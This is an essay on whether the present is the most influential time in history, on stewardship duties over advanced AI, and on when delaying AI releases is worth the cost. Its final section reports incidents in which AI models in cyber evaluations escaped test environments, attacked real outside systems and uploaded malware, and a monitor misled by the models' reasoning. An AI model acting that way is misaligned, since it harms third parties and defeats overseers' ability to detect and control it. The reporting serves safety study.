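MacAskill's second argument does not depend on his prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They knew nothing of the dangers from asteroids or supervolcanoes, had no way to prevent them, and probably regarded slavery as natural. We would much rather they had left money to us than tried to improve the distant future directly. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, before scientists worked out that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2300 may likewise wish that we had left money to them.

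Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits with shaping the argument, disputed its historical claims in the discussion of the 2019 post. Pioneers such as Turing and Good discussed the dangers of AI when the field was new, so someone looking for threats to humanity in the 1950s could have found this one. Shulman also pointed out that the first people in a field get the best opportunities, and that founding the field of AI safety does far more good per person than making it 1% bigger. MacAskill mainly considers how growing knowledge increases people's leverage over time, and gives less weight to how crowding reduces it.

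Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill compares how much good people could do by spending directly at different times, whereas a donor has to choose between spending and investing today. If the two had started out equally valuable and their value had risen at the same rate throughout history, spending would have become steadily more effective. But it would still be only as good as investing now, so the trend would give no reason to wait. Mogensen adds that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from investing. For example, winning people over to altruism counts as investing, while shaping a society's lasting values apparently counts as spending.

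The argument also assumes that wiser people in the future will still be able to act. If a few governments or companies lock in the future in the 2030s, people in 2300 won't be able to change it, however much better they understand ethics. Someone who already doubts that lock-in is close can reasonably expect leverage to grow, but the trend since 1600 is poor evidence about whether lock-in is close.

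### What is unusual about the present

MacAskill thinks that two arguments on the other side both justify a large move away from the prior. One is that humanity still lives on a single planet. If our descendants spread through the galaxy, each of us today will have controlled an unusually large share of the total resources. We can also reach almost anyone alive in an instant, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years and one across the galaxy takes 100,000. But people may stay on Earth, or at least within the solar system, for tens of thousands of years, and everyone alive in that time would share this advantage.

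The other argument, which MacAskill considers the strongest, is that the present rate of economic growth cannot last. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy 10^19 times the size of today's. Periods of fast growth must therefore be rare, and people are most likely to invent whatever technology decides the future during one of them. Someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years.

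The 10% is far higher than 1 in 100 million, but it covers 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, it gives each one 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range. Singling out this century requires a reason to think that growth will peak soon. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that growth has accelerated before, and that if AI makes it accelerate again, humanity could reach the limits of what is possible within this century. MacAskill had already argued that rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, so people who care about the distant future may have less leverage then, even though more is being decided.

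### Three objections to the prior

Mogensen thinks MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that we live in a dangerous time and might not survive it.

To fit Parfit's meaning, the claim should say only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, and this changes the calculation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a million people will ever live. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person's chance of being the most influential is about 1 in 20, because half the time there are only ten people, and then the chance is 1 in 10. Dividing 1 by the average number of people, about 500,000, would wrongly give 1 in 500,000. In Mogensen's terms,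 if *N* is the number of people to come, in millions, the prior is the average of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the average *N*.

Small values of *N* dominate that average. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, which would mean a 10% chance that *N* is only 7,700. That possibility alone makes the prior at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, but only about 1,300 times higher than MacAskill's more cautious 1 in 100 million.

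Nearly all of the increase comes from the case in which humanity is about to end, when it is easy to rank high among the few people still to come. If the future is long, the chance stays as tiny as MacAskill said. The correction also depends on how people treat their own existence as evidence. Some philosophers, including MacAskill, also accept the self-indication assumption, which says that my existence favours worlds with many people. With that assumption, the answer in the coin example returns to exactly 1 in 500,005, or 1 divided by the average. Mogensen is right about what Parfit meant, but the mathematics is less one-sided than his paper suggests.

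Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, objected to treating all times as equally likely to be the most influential. If extinction or lock-in happens early, it can't happen again later, so the chance of being at the decisive moment should fall over time. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has had *n* opportunities to happen and never has, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at 1 in *n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this one. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treats the coming century as a twentieth of history so far, which gives a chance of about 5%. A variant of the rule that he likes better gives 2.5%.

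MacAskill answered that it felt as if "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". By the same rule, the first human being should have expected a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. The result also depends on whether one counts from the first humans, the first mammals or the first computers. And the rule would have led people to expect a decisive event long ago, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one. Ord accepted that this last point counts against the rule, and said he would use it only for events that block later ones. He also said that MacAskill's approach has a worse problem, because it implies, before anyone looks at the evidence, that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible.

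| Prior | Where it comes from | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million trillion | MacAskill, with a trillion trillion people to come | about 110,000 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, with a hundred trillion people to come | about 11 million |
| 1 in 77,000 | Mogensen, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | about 8,600 |
| 1 in 40 | Ord's preferred rule, counting lives | 4.3 |
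| 1 in 20 | Laplace's rule, counting lives | 2.1 |

The rows do not all concern the same claim. MacAskill and Mogensen ask whether a given person is among the most influential, while Ord asks whether a decisive event will happen this century, which many people might be powerless to affect. Even so, the priors differ so widely that the conclusion depends almost entirely on which one is chosen. The evidence would still have to be far stronger than "decisive" if we start from Mogensen's figure, but evidence as strong as one or two decent trials would be enough if we start from Ord's. Someone who gave Ord's 5% only a one-in-ten chance of being the right starting point, and MacAskill's prior the rest, would begin at about 0.5% and need evidence that raises the odds by a factor of just 22. MacAskill's argument works only for people who are almost certain that his kind of prior is correct, and the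 objections to that prior are too strong to justify such certainty.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that most of the coincidence lies in living so early. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, being among the first 100 billion is a one in ten trillion coincidence, whatever one believes about AI. Shlegeris estimated that about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive now, so living in the decisive century is only about ten times as surprising as living this early. It is also quite plausible that early times are decisive, because a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread over many stars. Anyone who finds this too strange to believe should doubt that the future will be long, or that the world is what it seems, before doubting that early people matter.

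Shlegeris also argued that the same reasoning undermines the advice to save. If money can grow for centuries, people who live early enough to invest it have extraordinary power over the future. A prior that makes it nearly impossible for us to be special also makes it nearly impossible for us to have that power.

### MacAskill's change of mind

In 2025 MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that his views had changed a lot. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years and was working full time on how to prepare for it.

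He gave three reasons. First, since writing the original argument, he had informally compared two ways of making predictions: projecting broad trends on the assumption that the present is nothing special (the "outside view") and examining the mechanisms at work (the "inside view"). The inside view had better predicted the spread of COVID in early 2020, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Second, the evidence about AI had improved. Models were scoring well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had measured how fast computing power and efficiency were growing. Third, AI companies were increasing their investment from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring more progress than any other period of that length.

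The first reason is the weakest. MacAskill wished he had kept score formally, and a tally from memory tends to leave out confident inside-view predictions that failed. He also acknowledged that superforecasters did not share his conclusions, though this matters less now, given their record on AI since then. The investment argument is the most important for the hinge debate because it gives a reason to single out these years from the next hundred centuries, which the argument from economic growth did not.

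In 2019, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%. Going from there to 10% takes evidence 11 to 111 times likelier on one view than the other, rather than ten million times, because he had already made most of the shift by 2019. Several years of surprising progress in AI could plausibly provide that evidence.

MacAskill mainly changed his view of how soon and how quickly AI would transform the world. He and Moorhouse argue that if AI packs a century of progress into a decade, people will face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. This would make the coming years more pivotal, but acting effectively also requires knowing what to do. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours "I have no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would be like. Speed can also make decisions worse. He recalled Robert Kennedy's remark that if American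 leaders had had 24 hours to deal with the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days, they would probably have taken much riskier actions.

### Leverage if AI comes in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Many people who expect advanced AI very soon also think that their work matters most if they are right, because few others are preparing for that case and the danger is greatest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, questions this. It compares how much good people could do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is.

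According to the note, the value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of improving that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. People who focus on short timelines usually think about the reduction in risk and forget that its value depends on how good the future would be.

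Two Forethought researchers estimated how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or cooperation. One got 0.21 for a transition in 2027 and 0.27 for one in 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ by a factor of four or five, but both are higher for 2035, by about 30% and 50%. They think a fast transition in 2027 would make it more likely that a handful of people end up in control. Both estimates fall again for 2045, mainly because the researchers expect China to have more influence by then.

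So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once may well manage this. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People who work on making the future better, rather than preventing a takeover, may have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2045, since takeover is then less likely to wipe out their gains.

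The numbers are guesses, and the researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The distinction between kinds of work is more reliable. Whether this is the time of greatest leverage depends on the kind of work, even for people who agree about everything AI will do. Nobody knows which date is right, and in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for planning across the whole range, with a portfolio of work that covers early and late arrivals.

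### Which decisions need uniqueness

At a 5% return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. To justify spending its endowment now instead of keeping it for 2226, a foundation would have to believe that a dollar does at least 17,000 times as much good today as it will then, which would make the present close to unique. But the foundation only has to compare the present with times its money can reach, not with all of history. Over 20 years, the same return multiplies money by about 2.7, so spending now is better if a dollar does at least 2.7 times as much good today as it would in 2046. If there is also a one in five chance that a catastrophe or a seizure of power makes the fund useless before then, the threshold falls to about 2.1. It is easy to believe that some work on AI meets that threshold, and this requires no view about the next trillion people.

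MacAskill rejects the idea that living at an "enormously influential" time is enough, because one could still save resources for an even more influential time. His objection holds for money, but not for decisions and work that can't be postponed. A regulator who must decide in 2027 whether a company may release a model can't leave the decision to someone wiser in 2200, and neither can the company. Engineers can't save their working years for later either. These people need to know only whether taking care over AI does more good than the other things they could do with the same authority or time, and high leverage now is enough for that, even if a later time would offer more.

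An argument depends on this time being unique when it uses the claim that there will never be another chance to justify what people would otherwise refuse to do, such as suspending ordinary legal limits or racing ahead of a rival at any risk. This version of the claim has the least evidence behind it. Li Si used it to urge the king to conquer his neighbours before they could organise.

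## Why high stakes might create a duty of care

A duty of care does not depend on living at a special moment in history. In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a Scottish café and, by her account, found a decomposed snail in the bottle. A friend had paid for it, so she had no contract with the café or the manufacturer. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care because it can foresee that carelessness could injure them and they cannot inspect a sealed bottle.

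The argument that AI calls for stewardship has a similar form:

1. Advanced AI could have very large effects on people's lives.
2. Some of those effects could be impossible to undo.
3. Most of the people affected have little or no say in the decisions that produce them.
4. Some people can influence the outcome, and can tell at least roughly which choices are better.
5. People with that kind of power over others who cannot protect themselves owe them care, and an account of how they use the power.

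If all five premises are true, the people who can influence AI have a duty of stewardship. The first four premises are factual and the fifth is moral. People who make this argument often leave the fifth unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because facts about AI alone can't show what anyone owes others.

The first premise is the least controversial, since even people who regard AI as a normal technology compare it to electricity. The second is true as a claim about what could happen, and the argument doesn't depend on a stronger claim. If all the damage could be repaired, people with influence over AI would still owe others care, but they could often meet that duty afterwards by paying compensation or changing a bad law. When nobody can repair the damage, they have to take care in advance.

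The third premise is only partly true. Customers can refuse to buy AI products, and voters can replace a government. But Kenyans can't vote on the American laws that govern most frontier developers, and people born in 2100 will have had no say in anything decided now. If everyone affected had freely accepted the risk, developers would owe them little more than honest information.

The fourth premise is the weakest, since nobody knows which laws or institutions would most improve the distant future. A developer may also argue that if it stops, a less careful rival will carry on. The rival reduces the developer's influence, but rarely to zero. Some choices are clearly better without any theory of the long run, such as reporting test results honestly and protecting a dangerous model from thieves. The duty grows with what a person knows and can do, so a chief executive owes more than a junior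 programmer, who owes more than a customer.

None of the five premises is about how the present compares with other times. Even if 2140 turns out to be far more decisive than 2026, today's engineers still owe people care, just as a surgeon owes today's patient care even if a sicker one arrives tomorrow. The argument also doesn't require a high probability of catastrophe.

### Jonas on power and responsibility

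The ginger-beer maker had a duty to avoid injuring its customers, but not to look after later generations. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a much wider duty. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that traditional rules such as "love thy neighbour" assume that the person who acts and the person affected are alive at the same time. This made sense while human tools could do no lasting harm to the world. But the effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over time and may be irreversible, so later generations have to act in a situation that earlier ones created.

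Jonas proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasted it with Immanuel Kant's test, under which you may act on a principle only if you could will, without contradicting yourself, that everybody follow it. You can want to sacrifice the whole future for a happy present without contradicting yourself, so Kant's test does not forbid it. Jonas addressed his rule mainly to governments, because private choices seldom have such large effects.

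Jonas also thought that our power to act had outgrown our power to foresee the results. He concluded that people have a duty to learn as much as they can, and to treat what they still don't know as a reason for restraint. He was writing about ecology and medicine, but the point applies to AI, whose progress has repeatedly surprised expert forecasters.

Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas models the duty that comes with power on a parent's duty to a newborn. The child has signed no contract and may never give anything back, but its need and the parent's ability to help are enough to create the duty. The model also suits people not yet born, because they cannot bargain with us or return a favour.

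Jonas looked to biology for a firmer foundation than this example. He reasoned that living things strive to go on living, so their existence has value for them, and concluded that life ought to continue. Chernilo finds this direct appeal to nature naive and even troubling. A tapeworm also strives to survive, but few people conclude that they should help it. Jonas had admitted in the 1972 essay that the search for a foundation was "where I get stuck".

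The failure of this proof weakens the case for a duty of care less than one might expect. Gaba (2003) reviewed environmental ethics and found that virtually all writers accept that future people deserve moral consideration, but disagree about what we owe them and why. A person can know that it is wrong to bury leaking poison under a future school without settling that dispute.

Jonas's later work contains a stricter rule that is harder to apply. Nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books quotes it. Taken literally, the rule forbids building AI if there is the slightest chance that it ends humanity. But humanity would also face some risk without advanced AI, from nuclear war or engineered diseases that AI might have helped to prevent. If every option carries some risk of extinction, the rule forbids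 them all, and people still have to compare the risks.

### The OECD principles and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Governments adopted the language of stewardship in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, whose ministers revised the text in May 2024. The recommendation's five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" cover benefits to people and the planet, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The safety principle includes being able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

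The principles are meant for all "stakeholders", which the OECD defines as everyone involved in AI or affected by it. By that definition, the stewards include both a bank that uses an algorithm to assess loan applications and the applicants it rejects. The accountability principle is more useful because it makes those who build or run AI answerable according to their role and responsible for managing risks according to their ability to act. This fits the fourth premise well, but the principle does not specify who judges them or what happens if they fail, and OECD recommendations are not legally binding.

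Pope Leo XIV reached a more demanding conclusion from Catholic social teaching, which holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and that private property is legitimate only within that limit. In paragraph 67 of his first encyclical, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he counts algorithms and data among these goods, and in paragraphs 71 and 72 he objects to a few actors deciding alone. He signed the encyclical, a letter setting out church teaching, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and industrial capitalism.

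Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* includes the pope's call for "disarming" AI, by which he means ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance. He also wants communities to take part in oversight, not merely receive "decisions made elsewhere".

Readers who reject the theology can reach part of this conclusion another way. Developers train their models on text that vast numbers of people wrote, usually without asking them. This gives the public some claim to share in the benefits. That claim is a weaker reason to give everyone the models themselves, because a model that can help design a plague would be dangerous if everyone had it.

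### Owners, trustees and stewards

The three roles differ in what a person may do with a thing and who can object.

| | Owner | Trustee | Steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts for** | Themselves | The beneficiaries of the trust | Other people, often unnamed or unborn |
| **May use the thing up** | Yes, within the law | Only as the terms of the trust allow | No, unless this serves those people |
| **Answers to** | Nobody, beyond ordinary law | The beneficiaries and a court, which can remove the trustee | Often nobody with the power to act |

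A trustee is a steward with enforceable duties, and some lawyers have wanted to give future generations that stronger protection. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine French nuclear testing in the Pacific. The court dismissed the request, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote in dissent that it should act as trustee of future generations' rights, as a national court does for an infant who cannot speak.

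A frontier developer can be both an owner and a steward. It owns its models and may sell or delete them, but it does not own the elections, labour markets or public health that those models could change. Owning a car, similarly, does not give someone the right to drive it through a crowd. The stewardship argument therefore still applies to a developer that owns its technology.

### When waiting is worth the cost

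The hardest decisions for a steward who accepts the duty concern steps that nobody can reverse. Suppose a company could release a powerful system now or a year from now. Waiting would give up 10 units of benefit, but it would also give researchers time to cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would destroy 1,000 units, so waiting would avoid an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, exactly equal to the benefit given up.

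In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. He asked whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause.

| Case | Cost of delay | Size of loss | Chance of loss | Expected loss avoided | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 2% → 1% | 10 | 0 |
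| Cheaper delay | 5 | 1,000 | 2% → 1% | 10 | +5 |
| Costlier delay | 20 | 1,000 | 2% → 1% | 10 | −10 |
| Larger loss | 10 | 5,000 | 2% → 1% | 50 | +40 |
| Mostly repairable loss | 10 | 100 | 2% → 1% | 1 | −9 |
| Slow safety research | 10 | 1,000 | 2% → 1.8% | 2 | −8 |
| Higher risk, also halved | 10 | 1,000 | 10% → 5% | 50 | +40 |
| A second year of waiting | 10 | 1,000 | 1% → 0.5% | 5 | −5 |

If people could repair most of the damage, the company should release the system and fix problems as they appear, as firms do with most software. The case for waiting also depends on how many percentage points a delay would cut from the risk, whatever the starting risk. If a system has a 50% chance of causing disaster now and will still have a 50% chance next year, that risk is no reason to delay release by a year, though it may be a reason never to release the system.

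Waiting can also preserve the chance to decide later with better information, which economists call option value. Suppose the 2% is the chance of a hidden flaw that would cause the disaster, and that a year of tests would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the company will cancel the release when the tests find a flaw, the chance of disaster falls to 1%. But if it will release the system whatever the tests find, the delay loses 10 units of value and the chance of disaster stays at 2%.

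Rivals can also cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a competitor releases its own system during the year, with a 4% risk of the same disaster. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%, barely below the 2% risk of rushing, and the expected loss avoided falls from 10 units to 1. This is a reason for developers to agree on a joint delay, but a much weaker reason for any of them to rush, because rushing keeps the risk at 2%.

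### The case for speed

The loss from delay might be far greater than 10 units. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

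In the simplest version of the argument, the average person alive today has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence arrives safely, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

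This number depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The threshold also falls if people value distant years somewhat less than near ones. With the 3% annual discount rate that Bostrom uses in later versions, it is about 44% for the same choice between building now and never building.

Bostrom then lets the steward choose a date. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The table applies his basic formula, without discounting.

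| Chance of extinction if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research barely advances, and soon unnecessary if it advances very fast, so the longest delays fall in between.

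One of the formula's inputs biases these results towards speed. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which makes the average remaining life 40 years. But about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive now have decades left and would survive a short delay. With a 0.75% death rate, the recommended wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

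Bostrom's more detailed models are less sensitive to this. In them, safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system in confinement and use its help. If he assumes that the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 at that point, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically, partly because of the 3% discount rate. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to move quickly to AGI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment.

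The actual death rate gives a rough real-world version of the waiting example. If superintelligence would prevent every death, and only people now alive count, a one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only some deaths, a smaller reduction would justify the delay.

Whether future people count matters even more. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of these calculations, and says the results do not support any particular policy by themselves. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that counting possible future people can justify even very long delays if they reduce existential risk. Jonas would also have questioned whether abolishing ageing would be good. In the 1972 essay, he feared that a world with almost no deaths would have room for almost no births, and so would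 lose the people who see everything for the first time.

The surgery comparison fails because a heart patient chooses the operation, while a developer that launched superintelligence would be imposing the risk on eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Average life expectancy also leaves out who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the test, because 4% of 1,400 years is 56 years, which is more than 40. Almost nobody would call this good stewardship. The example shows that a higher average life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch, though it does not refute the arithmetic.

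Some readers rejected Bostrom's whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position a form of accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people, since they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general endorsement of acceleration. The reply was that the interests of existing people are one part of a plausible moral view and deserve separate study.

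That defence is fair, and stewards have to count the people who die while they wait. But the argument is weaker as advice to a company. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors should be willing to accept a higher one. So a company's willingness to launch is poor evidence that everyone else should accept the risk.

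### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, a very different group, made up of scientists and public figures, called for a halt to superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on its development until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

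The two conditions correspond to two premises of the stewardship argument. Scientific consensus deals with irreversible harm, and public support deals with people who have no say. The Statement also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says this is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The requirement would still act as a ban until both conditions were met, which could take a very long time.

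The institute's evidence about public opinion is useful, but its president, Max Tegmark, exaggerated it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports an American poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development, which Tegmark described as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But some of that 95% may want regulation without opposing a race, and others may have no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence, though the poll covered only one country and could not include future generations.

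Bostrom and the signatories disagree most sharply about how anyone would learn that superintelligence is safe. If researchers can learn the most important facts only from the real system, a ban on development prevents them from ever meeting the first condition. But a pause after a superintelligence exists comes too late if it is dangerous even in a laboratory. Studying weaker systems avoids both problems only if the lessons apply to much stronger ones, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

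Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret programmes, to less careful countries or, if national security were exempt, to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. A global authority strong enough to enforce the ban might become tyrannical. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes. They are a strong argument against a badly enforced ban, but a much weaker one against a short agreement between leading developers that inspectors can verify.

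### Resilience

Stewards can also try to make disasters smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. In the waiting example, where the risk is 2%, halving the loss from 1,000 units to 500 saves an expected 10 units. A year's delay saves the same amount but postpones the benefits. Hospitals can practise working without computers, governments can keep vaccine factories ready, and banks can avoid relying on a single AI supplier.

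Much of this resilience work would be worth doing whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2060, and it also protects against human attackers and ordinary accidents. It requires less agreement about who should control AI. But resilience helps only if people survive a disaster and still have the power to respond, so it would be no use after extinction and could not remove a dictator with an automated army. It therefore works best against recoverable harms and does little about the irreversible ones, which are what make waiting attractive.

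### Who is entitled to steer

All these proposals assume that somebody may decide for everyone else. An essay from Econlib, an economics website, objects to the same assumption in discussions of stewardship of the earth. When people say that "we" are stewards, it is unclear who "we" are, and which of us own what the others merely look after. A steward in the ordinary sense is an employee who manages someone else's property, but nobody hired the stewards of humanity's future. Critics make a similar objection to AI developers, who they think have appointed themselves.

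The objection defeats any argument that infers a right to rule directly from high stakes, but the five premises do not rely on that inference. A driver owes care to pedestrians but has no authority to tell them where to walk, and a developer's duty likewise gives it no authority over the public. Declining to guide AI's development does not avoid the problem, because a company that trains a model and a government that does not intervene have both made choices that affect other people.

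The charge of paternalism is still partly right. A woman with terminal cancer might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, while her healthy 20-year-old neighbour might refuse a risk of 1%. A steward would override the woman by delaying AI and the neighbour by launching it. The relationship between a parent and a newborn is a poor model here because the woman and her neighbour can both speak for themselves. A steward has no good reason to avoid asking them or to reject limits that they and other citizens set.

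We can't ask people who will live in 2150 what they want. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, Jonas wrote that the present generation should not try to bring about "a particular image of man" but should "keep open the horizon of possibilities". This limits what a steward may do on behalf of future people. It supports preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because either would take away their choices, but it doesn't support building today's values into machines that later generations cannot change, however good those values seem now.

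## What careful stewardship would require in practice

To keep the future open for other people, a steward of AI has to find out what a system can do before anyone relies on it, set in advance the level of risk at which work stops, prefer reversible steps, keep power spread out, share the benefits, and represent people who are absent. The order matters because a developer that doesn't know how its system behaves can't judge how risky the system is or which steps it could later undo.

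### Finding out what a system can do

Developers test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, testers build a practice network, hide a secret in it and ask the model to retrieve the secret. They usually switch off the finished product's safeguards, since these would hide the ability. Behaviour is harder to test than ability because a model will encounter far more situations than anyone can try out, and it may act differently when it identifies a situation as a test.

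Several of these exercises went wrong in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth of its own in September. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

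In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers concluded that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue ("biased reasoning") and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task ("recklessness"). When the researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

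Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had given no warning. Nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its permitted limits. One of the company's automated monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, also flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

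Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict ordinary behaviour, because the automated tester tries to provoke the model, and the newer models misbehaved only after correctly writing that the situation was fake.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, is more pessimistic. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he named autonomous agents as the central threat and asked for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safer, with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and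 German governments, so he too has an interest in how people interpret the events.

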